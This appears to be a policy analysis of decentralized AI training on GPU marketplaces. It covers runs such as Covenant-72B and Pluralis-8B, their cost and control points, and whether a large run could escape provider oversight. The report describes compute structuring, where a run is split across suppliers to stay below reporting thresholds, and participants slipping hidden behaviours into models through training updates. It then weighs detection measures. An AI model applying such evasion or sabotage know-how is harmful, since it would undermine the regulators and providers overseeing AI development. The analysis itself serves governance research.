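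Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B and also splits the model between machines. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that training ran on 48 single A100s in five US data centers, at about 65 percent of the speed of centralized training. TAO Daily calls it the largest decentralized training run ever announced.

That is true only if size means the number of weights. Forty-eight A100s have about the same peak speed as 15 H100s. If a conventional cluster reaches 40 percent of peak and Orion reached 65 percent of that, Orion could perform about 10²² FLOP in 30 days. Training 100 billion weights on 20 tokens each, a common guideline, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly ten years on this hardware, though a design that uses only some of its weights for each token would need less. Orion-100B is good evidence that a model this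 large can run across ordinary internet links, but not that anyone has fully trained one that way.

A similar distinction applies to DiLoCoX, a method from June 2025. 0G, a blockchain company, presents it as a rival to Covenant-72B because it worked with 107 billion weights, but 0G's own comparison lists it as a general training framework, not a single completed model.

In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a proposed run with a trillion weights on the network that hosted Covenant-72B. The plan was announced soon after a governance crisis on the network. Covenant-72B remains the largest of these runs by known total FLOP.

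*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid communication between stages altogether by giving each block of layers its own training goal, so that a machine can train one block without waiting for the rest. In a small test on Wikipedia text, run on one GPU rather than over the internet, the model's error was 1.36, against about 1.32 for a conventional model. In simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of the machines' updates arrived in time. BlockTrain could eventually suit gaming cards well, but it is far less proven than Pluralis's approach.

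### Where the machines came from

INTELLECT-1 used data-center servers from approved participants, so its organizers could know who supplied them. Covenant-72B had no list of approved participants, and people took part by registering on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in its own token for contributing to AI projects. At least 70 registered identities contributed over the run, and an average round counted the work of about 17.

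Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower limit on the number of participants, because a registration can change hands. But the true number could also be lower, because one person could have held several registrations. The blockchain therefore cannot show whether 70 independent parties trained the model or a few firms with many servers each did.

Many of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B were probably servers in professional facilities, rather than the hobbyist computers that the term "consumer GPUs" suggests. Of 330 machines, 55 percent had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, but 22 percent had an L40S, a data-center card whose share grew until it was the most common model. The median machine had a download speed of 703 megabits per second and 504 gigabytes of system memory, compared with 32 or 64 gigabytes in a typical gaming computer. Some of the machines may well have been rented, because Vast.ai's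 hosts offer this kind of hardware. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at the same moment. Avraham and colleagues suggest an outage at a compute provider, a network fault or one operator withdrawing as possible causes.

Pluralis admitted about 60 volunteer machines at a time and reached that limit within two days. Requests to join came from 612 network addresses, of which 208 were admitted at least once. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run kept its speed for most of the period. After the mass departure, the model recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. A marketplace host who unplugs a machine would therefore do little damage to a run like this.

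Training over the internet may need fewer outsiders than it seems to. Pluralis ran all of the first and last stages itself and kept four of its own machines in each of the five stages between them. If those were as fast as its other machines, the company supplied about 56 percent of the run's computing power.

### Who could have stopped the runs

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call training "distributed" if one coordinator runs it across several sites and "decentralized" if it uses contributed machines with no coordinator. Large AI companies already do distributed training. OpenAI, for example, used several data centers to train GPT-4.5. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no system had fully achieved decentralized training. The 2026 runs came closer but still depended on particular organizations.

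Pluralis could have stopped the Pluralis-8B training run at any time. It operated the model's first and last stages, which all text had to pass through, and only its machines averaged the weights. It also controlled admission, and could remove contributors by declining to renew the short-lived digital credential that each of their machines held. Avraham and colleagues say that the run was not decentralized, although they want later versions to work without a central party.

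Each contributor held only one stage of the model. Pluralis hopes to make it impossible to copy the rest, so that the people who train a model can share the income from it. In this run, Pluralis had machines in every stage and stored copies of their weights, so it could have assembled the whole model.

Every participant in Covenant-72B held all the weights, and no stage belonged to the organizers. Control lay with a validator and with Cloudflare, a large US internet company. The validator, a program, scored participants' work and decided whose changes counted in each round, and participants exchanged their changes through Cloudflare storage accounts. If the validator had stopped, the official run would have stopped too, though anyone with a recent copy of the weights could have tried to start again elsewhere. Cloudflare could have closed the accounts, which would at least have interrupted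 the exchange until participants moved to another storage firm.

So both runs had someone an authority could have approached, but it was not the GPU supplier in either case. A host that rented a machine to one participant could have stopped that participant's work, but this would have barely affected the rest of the run.

### Rejecting false or lazy work

A training run open to strangers has to deal with participants who do no work, copy somebody else's, or try to damage the model. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet to judge each submission by its effect on the model. The validator measures the model's error on a small sample of text, applies the participant's change, and measures the error again, which should fall if the work was useful.

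Gauntlet also assigns each participant particular training data. If a submission improves the model more on random data than on the data assigned to its sender, the sender probably did not do the assigned work and gets a negative score. Simpler tests check that each participant is online and has an up-to-date copy of the model. The system ranks participants over many rounds because a single small sample can mislead. It accepts at most 20 submissions per round and scales down unusually large changes so that one participant cannot dominate the average.

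Gauntlet rewards work that improves the model without identifying who did it. Somebody who registers nonexistent GPUs, as io.net's attackers did, therefore gains little. Because an organizer can reward good work without knowing who owns the wallet, concern about cheating gives an open training run little reason to adopt KYC.

This approach wastes computing power. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round and the validator used 16.9 submissions, so about 31 percent went unused. Some of the unused submissions were honest and sound, because the organizers deliberately attracted a few more participants than they needed so that somebody could replace anyone who left. Judging by its settings, the run must have taken about 80 days. At $50 per server-hour, the unused submissions would have cost the participants about $700,000, out of a total of roughly $2.4 million. The validator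 also needed computing power, but it used less by testing only a few participants at a time.

Pluralis relied more on controlling who and what could join. Its admission service checked that each machine had at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, a fast enough connection, and an unmodified copy of the company's software running. Contributors had accounts, so Pluralis could exclude any who misbehaved, but the admission checks that Avraham and colleagues describe do not cover the machine owner's legal name. A software check is less direct than Gauntlet's test because it has to establish what is running on a computer that Pluralis does not control.

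New machines then spent 500 steps, or about seven hours, catching up before their changes counted. If every machine that joined had finished catching up, the process would have taken about 9 percent of the contributors' GPU time. The delay mainly protected the model from outdated weights, but it also let Pluralis remove machines with unreliable connections before they could do harm. A machine that failed two of any three rounds of averaging had to leave.

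Neither system can rule out subtle sabotage. A participant might submit changes that improve the model on ordinary text but also teach it a hidden behavior, which a test of average error could easily miss. An organizer that rents all the machines and runs its own software on them faces less of this risk, although a dishonest host could still interfere.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

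All of these were pretraining runs, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers then improve the model using much less computing power, and some of this later work suits scattered machines better than pretraining does.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the computing, and the machines that do it do not need to communicate with one another. They download the latest weights and send back text. A model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each is 64 gigabytes, which takes about eight and a half minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. A 10,000-token answer is about 40 kilobytes. Machines can keep working with slightly old weights while the new ones download.

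Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model of that size, this way in 2025, with outside contributors generating the attempts. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They say the cause may have been a general flaw in how researchers were using reinforcement learning at the time, rather than the scattered machines.

This kind of work is partly easier to check than pretraining. If the task is a mathematics problem, a grader can quickly see whether the answer is right. But the organizer also needs to know that the answer came from the current model, since a contributor could save money by running a smaller one. Prime Intellect has developed cryptographic proofs that let other machines verify a contributor's work.

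The company went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, which it released in November 2025. It used 512 H200s with fast links to further train an existing open model with 106 billion weights. It most likely chose a single cluster for convenience, because a developer that can rent a whole cluster avoids slow downloads, unreliable contributors and the work of checking them. Even a company founded to promote decentralized training may prefer this when it mainly wants a good model.

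Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples, needs even less computing. BigScience's *Petals* lets people fine-tune models of up to 405 billion weights from a single consumer GPU by using layers that volunteers host on other machines. It produces at most about six tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model, which is fast enough for a chatbot but too slow for processing billions of tokens.

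Covenant AI fine-tuned Covenant-72B into a chatbot offline rather than over the internet, using about 14.8 billion tokens of examples. That took roughly 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over 1 percent of the computing used for pretraining. Eight H100s at 40 percent of peak could do that much computing in about 23 days, although their memory is too small for a 72-billion-weight model unless the software stores part of the training data elsewhere or adjusts only some of the weights. For work on this scale, a renter may need only one or two ordinary marketplace machines and no low-communication method.

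## Could a large training run escape provider oversight?

Fine-tuning may need only one or two rented machines, but training a powerful model from scratch takes thousands of GPUs for months. Whether someone could do this on GPU marketplaces without any supplier recognizing the job depends mostly on the size of the run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4 in 2023, would be difficult but conceivable. The marketplaces do not have enough hardware for a run on the scale of the newest models.

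### Chips and cost

Running for 90 days (about 7.78 million seconds) at 30 percent of its peak speed, one H100 performs:

$$9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \times 7.78 \times 10^{6} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 4,300 H100s, and 10²⁶ takes about 43,000. The costs below use two prices per GPU-hour: $1.93, from the cheapest eight-H100 machine on Vast.ai in June 2026, and $2.73, Akash's average in November.

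| Total FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Cost | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 430 | $1.8–2.6 million | About twice Covenant-72B |
| 10²⁵ | 4,300 | $18–26 million | EU threshold for "systemic risk" |
| 10²⁶ | 43,000 | $180–260 million | Reporting threshold in the US order that President Trump revoked in 2025 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 217,000 | $0.9–1.3 billion | Grok 4 (2025) |
| 10²⁷ | 433,000 | $1.8–2.6 billion | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |

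The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a newer New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for GPT-6 Astra.

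Cost alone would not prevent a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups working on decentralized training had raised about $145 million, enough to pay for several such runs but not for one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Finding the chips is harder. The run needs 4,300 H100s, or about 540 servers with eight each. If the rough breakdown of Vast.ai's listings is right, the platform has about 3,500 H100s, and other customers are already using some of them. CCIR's *Vast.ai Observatory* (2026) recorded about 1,760 offers at a time in May across 12 types of chip, an average of fewer than 150 per type. The renter would have to use several marketplaces or add ordinary clouds, and would pay more once the cheapest machines were gone. At $3.39 per GPU-hour, the median across 53 suppliers that Narahari cites, the run would cost about $32 million.

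A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about four times the combined speed of every GPU on Vast.ai, even on a generous estimate that those GPUs together equal 10,000 H100s.

### What slow links and dropouts add

Thirty percent of peak is optimistic for machines that communicate over the internet. Covenant-72B's servers reached about 24 percent of peak while computing and spent 5.5 percent of the time exchanging results, so they averaged just under 23 percent. At that rate, performing 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes about 5,700 H100s. If machines also lose 9 percent of their time catching up after they join, as in Pluralis-8B, the run needs 6,300 H100s and costs between $26 million and $37 million.

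Those figures are for performing 10²⁵ operations, which is not the same as getting a model as good as one cluster would produce with them. In DiLoCo, the method in which groups of GPUs train alone between exchanges, results get worse as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, *n* groups need this many times more computing:

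$$1.5^{\log_8 n}$$

The estimated penalty is a factor of about 6 for 10,000 groups and about 3.7 for the 790 servers that hold 6,300 H100s. With those 790 servers, the run would take 11 months instead of three and cost roughly $100 million to $140 million. This estimate extrapolates a trend from eight groups to hundreds, so the true penalty could be quite different. Covenant-72B, which combined about 17 servers per round, showed no obvious penalty, though its better training data may have hidden one.

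Memory is a further obstacle. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model with about 290 billion weights under the common guideline of 20 training tokens per weight. At 16 bytes per weight, each copy of the model needs 4,600 gigabytes, but a server with eight H100s has 640. Each copy would therefore need about eight servers (64 H100s) with fast links between them, and Vast.ai and Akash arrange clusters like that only on request.

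A developer could instead train a smaller model for longer, but a model with 40 billion weights would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Splitting the model's layers between machines, as Pluralis did, also avoids the memory limit, but nobody appears to have completed such a run with a model of more than about 9 billion weights.

Larger groups would also waste less computing. The same 6,300 H100s would have a penalty of about 2.4 instead of 3.7 if they were arranged as 98 groups of 64. So the most efficient version of the run depends on linked clusters, which come from fewer and larger suppliers than single machines do.

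Gaming cards look cheaper. An RTX 4090 is about a third as fast as an H100, so 13,000 of them could reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 30 percent of peak, for about $10 million at 36 cents an hour per card. But Vast.ai probably has only about 10,000 consumer cards of all kinds, and their small memories would force the organizer to split the model across cards. When a run mixes fast and slow machines, the organizer also has to give the slow ones less work or make the others wait. Epoch AI regards this as a solvable engineering problem.

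### Epoch AI's projection

The most detailed published forecast is Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis. It found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about 5-fold a year. Internet runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink 4-fold each year and close in about five and a half years.

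Epoch AI did not expect the trend to last that long. It was fairly confident about bandwidth, because developers had combined only a few of the available methods. INTELLECT-1, a run of 6 × 10²² FLOP, sent its changes at eight bits per weight. Halving the bits and sending only a quarter of the changes would make room for a model eight times as large. Larger models also need proportionally more text, so training this one would take about 64 times the computing. Training while the data travels would allow another doubling in size, or four times the computing. Combined, these steps would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on connections like INTELLECT-1's, though no one has tested them all together at that scale.

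Epoch AI considered the binding limit on training over the internet to be how much hardware projects could attract, which it estimated from two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth around $30 billion, enough to build an AI data center capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concluded from these figures that internet training runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that growth could continue at its current pace for three to six years.

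The last step is inconsistent with the rest, because at 20-fold a year, 5,000-fold growth takes less than three years and 50-fold growth about 16 months. The precedents are also too favorable. Folding@home's computers could work almost independently, as Kryś and colleagues caution, and Bitcoin pays its miners a reward that no training network can yet match. But both errors make internet training look more promising than it is, so correcting them strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that it is unlikely to catch up this decade.

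Covenant-72B, a decentralized model from 2026, used less than twice as much computing as Consilience had in 2025. Keeping up with the earlier trend would have required a 20-fold increase, to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used about 2,000 times as much computing as Covenant-72B, so the gap between decentralized and frontier training has probably widened. One large run could restore the trend, and the network behind Covenant-72B may have had spare capacity. Epoch AI estimated the network's throughput at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but the finished run averaged only about 7 × 10¹⁶.

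Epoch AI examined how much compute volunteers and small companies could pool. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, worries about a single rich actor trying to hide a training run, which would face different limits. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs. After seeing the results, MIRI tightened its proposed treaty because the earlier version could in principle have let somebody train a dangerous model on thousands of small sets of chips. That scenario involves secretly owned hardware, so it is weak evidence of how much a marketplace could supply. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also considers such runs possible and recommends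 tracking chips and company accounts as well as setting limits on clusters.

### Compute structuring

Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training weakens oversight even if it never reaches the frontier. They are most concerned about compute structuring, in which a developer splits a training run across several suppliers so that none of them sees its full size. The name comes from banking, where structuring means breaking up a large cash deposit to stay below the amount a bank must report.

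Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, distinguish between splitting a training run across suppliers sequentially and in parallel. Sequential splitting needs no new training method, since each supplier continues from the previous one's saved weights. Parallel splitting used to be impractical over slow links, but low-communication training makes it much easier.

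A marketplace splits the work among hosts even if the renter has nothing to hide. In the 10²⁵ example, a host with one eight-H100 server would perform about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2 percent of the total. The host could not distinguish this from an ordinary three-month job using its own billing records. A company running the marketplace would see the whole run if it supplied all the servers to one account.

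Dividing a run among many hosts also makes it harder to shut down, because training methods that can continue when machines drop out can also continue when a host deliberately disconnects. Kryś and colleagues therefore worry about a future network with no "off-switch", whose machines coordinate among themselves and where no organization controls admission or combines the results. The 2026 runs still had organizers whom an authority could have approached.

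Shutting down training also does not delete the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run it on other hardware. Serving it to millions of people would still take many GPUs, which gives suppliers another chance to notice, but a small group of users would need very few.

### Would anyone notice?

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents the opposing case from the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run, so a government could monitor those companies' chip purchases even if the chips were spread across many buildings. Cloud firms also know their largest customers and could share that information to catch anyone who splits a run across several providers.

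This argument is convincing for frontier runs, because Epoch AI estimates that five companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It is less convincing for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the 4,300 H100s it would use are less than 0.03 percent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI counted worldwide. Many owners outside the top dozen have that many or could supply a large share of them.

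Even so, an order of that size would be conspicuous on a marketplace. It would cost $200,000 to $280,000 a day, several times what io.net takes in. At Akash's price, one day of the run would cost more than all the leases on Akash in the first quarter of 2026. Akash's ledger is public, so any observer would see the number of GPUs in use jump from its usual level of under 100, though not necessarily who was behind it or what the machines were doing. Vast.ai's hosts would notice the shortage in the market data available to them. But unusual demand alone would not be enough to identify a training run. During the shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis attributed a general rush for GPUs to demand for AI products and newly funded startups.

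Large companies also gain from the methods that help small ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, which would help a company that can't get that much electricity in one place. If large developers adopt each improvement, the frontier moves further ahead and small runs stay behind. Those small runs could still be harmful, because a model's capabilities don't depend on how far it trails the best one.

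A fixed FLOP limit also misses more capable models over time. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 20 in three years, so performance that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 5 × 10²³, almost exactly the compute used to train Covenant-72B. But Covenant-72B only roughly matched Llama 2, which was trained in 2023 with less than a tenth of 10²⁵ FLOP, so its efficiency gain was much smaller than the trend would predict. Toth and Oprisa, who designed BlockTrain, openly present decentralized training as a way to break the compute bottleneck that this kind of regulation depends on.

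### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Much smaller jobs are a more immediate problem for provider oversight. Fine-tuning an openly downloadable model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 240,000 times less than 10²⁵. Eight H100s could do it in about five hours for under $80, if the software adjusts only some of the weights so that everything fits in memory. No plausible compute threshold would single out this job, and a company could run it on its own server.

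A modified open-weight model could also be far more capable than anything trained from scratch over the internet. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Covenant-72B was about two or three years behind when it came out. Someone who wanted a model for cyberattacks would have little reason to organize 540 servers when they could modify a better model on one. Checks on renters could still help investigators afterwards, as in the password-cracking case, but controls on what developers release would matter more than counting FLOP.

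Reinforcement learning falls between these extremes and suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. More than 800 nodes took part in INTELLECT-2, and Epoch AI reports that generating answers used four times as much computing as training on them. Transformer noted that Heim and Pilz's reassurance was weakest for this kind of training because it doesn't need giant sites or new fiber-optic cables. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP that started from a strong open-weight model would need about 430 H100s for 90 days and cost around $2 million. The larger marketplaces could supply that, so such a run is a more realistic test of their oversight than a frontier run trained from scratch.

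### Identity checks and shared reports

The simplest remedy is to count each customer's use and ask for identification above a threshold. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which suppliers add up chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Unlike the TPP threshold in the US export rule, a chip-hour total reflects how long a job runs.

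A warning at 1 percent of 10²⁵ FLOP would apply to a customer who used about 43 H100s for 90 days. That costs roughly $180,000 to $260,000, so students, hobbyists and most startups would never reach the threshold. The FortiBleed password crackers would not have reached it either, because their 36 cards would have needed most of a year. A threshold that excludes ordinary renters is therefore much too high to detect most crime.

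Someone has to count usage across hosts, because none of the 540 servers in the example would reach even 1 percent alone. A company-run marketplace could count by account. On Akash, an outside body could count by wallet, but a renter with several wallets would look like several renters unless an identity check linked them.

Seferis and Fist extend the idea to several suppliers, which would report large jobs to a central body under customer codes instead of names. They conclude that detection is probably feasible under a few assumptions, including that fewer than ten suppliers can run frontier training and that those suppliers check customers' identities and share reports. They also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They count detection as a success if it forces the developer to take three years or more, because the frontier will have moved on by then.

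Marketplaces do not meet most of these assumptions. Vast.ai alone has hundreds of hosts, and most platforms do not establish a renter's legal name. Shared reports depend on identity checks, because two suppliers can give the same customer the same code only if both have verified who the customer is. The assumption about the number of suppliers still holds for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but marketplaces could not supply a run that large.

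There has been no full trial of such a system. Seferis and Fist tested their method by reasoning through scenarios rather than running it with cloud firms. Ansari describes the closest thing to an experiment, in which classifiers identified AI training jobs with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The jobs came from a cooperative computing center, and accuracy falls when a run spans several suppliers. A 5 percent error rate would also affect many ordinary renters. If only ten of 10,000 jobs were of concern and the errors fell evenly, the system would wrongly flag about 500 others.

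Ansari argues that the 2023 US executive order showed that reporting by cloud firms is feasible. That seems too strong, since the Commerce Department proposed the customer-identification rules but never put them into force.

Sharing reports would place almost no burden on small hosts on a company-run platform, because the company has the records. Large renters would lose some privacy. A regulator would learn how much computing a startup was buying from all its suppliers combined, and competitors could learn from a leak when the startup was training a new model.

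### Attestation and metering

Hardware attestation is a chip's signed proof of its identity or location. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip, the chip signs a statement with it, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. A trusted server can check the chip's location by timing its signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away.

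For marketplaces, attestation would be most useful against hosts that misrepresent their hardware. A host could not pass off a software copy as an H100 if the platform required a signature from a genuine chip. Attestation would also help an exporter show that its chips had not moved to a restricted country. But an unknown renter can still use a genuine H100 in a known building, and the chip's signature does not show whether 500 other servers are part of the same run.

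On-chip metering goes further by counting a chip's operations. In one design that Ansari reviews, 10,000 small security blocks would each track an allowance and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The H100 already has performance counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the owner. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Metering would still need a shared register, since someone would have to know which chips' counts to add together.

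Neither technology would directly cost renters much, but the burden would fall on hosts with older or cheaper cards. If a marketplace accepted only chips with the new features, someone who bought an RTX 4090 in 2024 would have to replace it or leave. Exempting gaming cards would avoid this with little loss of oversight, because those cards are poorly suited to the largest runs.

### Duties on hosts

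MIRI's treaty would place duties on whoever has the chips, requiring registration and monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power. MIRI chose that level so that ordinary people would not exceed it by accident. In April 2026 it added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This affects older data-center chips most, because they have a lot of memory for their speed. About 50 A100s would fit under the computing limit, but only 16 with 80 gigabytes each fit under the memory limit. According to MIRI's simulator, the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. MIRI expects that a technician would eventually report an operation with tens of thousands of sites, or an inspector would find it.

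Most home hosts would stay well below both limits, since it takes 48 RTX 4090s to exceed the first. A data center with three eight-H100 servers would have to register. The treaty's definition also includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", so 100 small hosts working on one renter's model could count as a single cluster during the run. It is unclear who would then be responsible, as with "linked data centers" in the US export rule.

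The same duty is a much heavier burden for a small host than for a large one. One RTX 4090 rented around the clock at 36 cents an hour brings in about $260 a month before electricity. Checking each renter's documents and keeping records for several years could easily take more time than that income is worth. Sixteen H100s bring in about $22,000 a month at Vast.ai's price, enough to pay for some paperwork. If every host had the same duties, hobbyists would probably leave first, although their hardware is the least useful for a large training run.

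Kryś and colleagues see decentralized training as a possible counterweight to the few companies that dominate AI, and as a way for hospitals and other owners of private data to train a model together without sharing their data. Rules that only a large data center can afford to follow would drive out smaller hosts and give those companies still more of the market. Most of that harm would be avoided if the marketplace checked its largest renters and hosts only had to keep basic records above a size threshold like MIRI's. These lighter rules would not reach wallet users on Akash, however, because they don't deal with a company.
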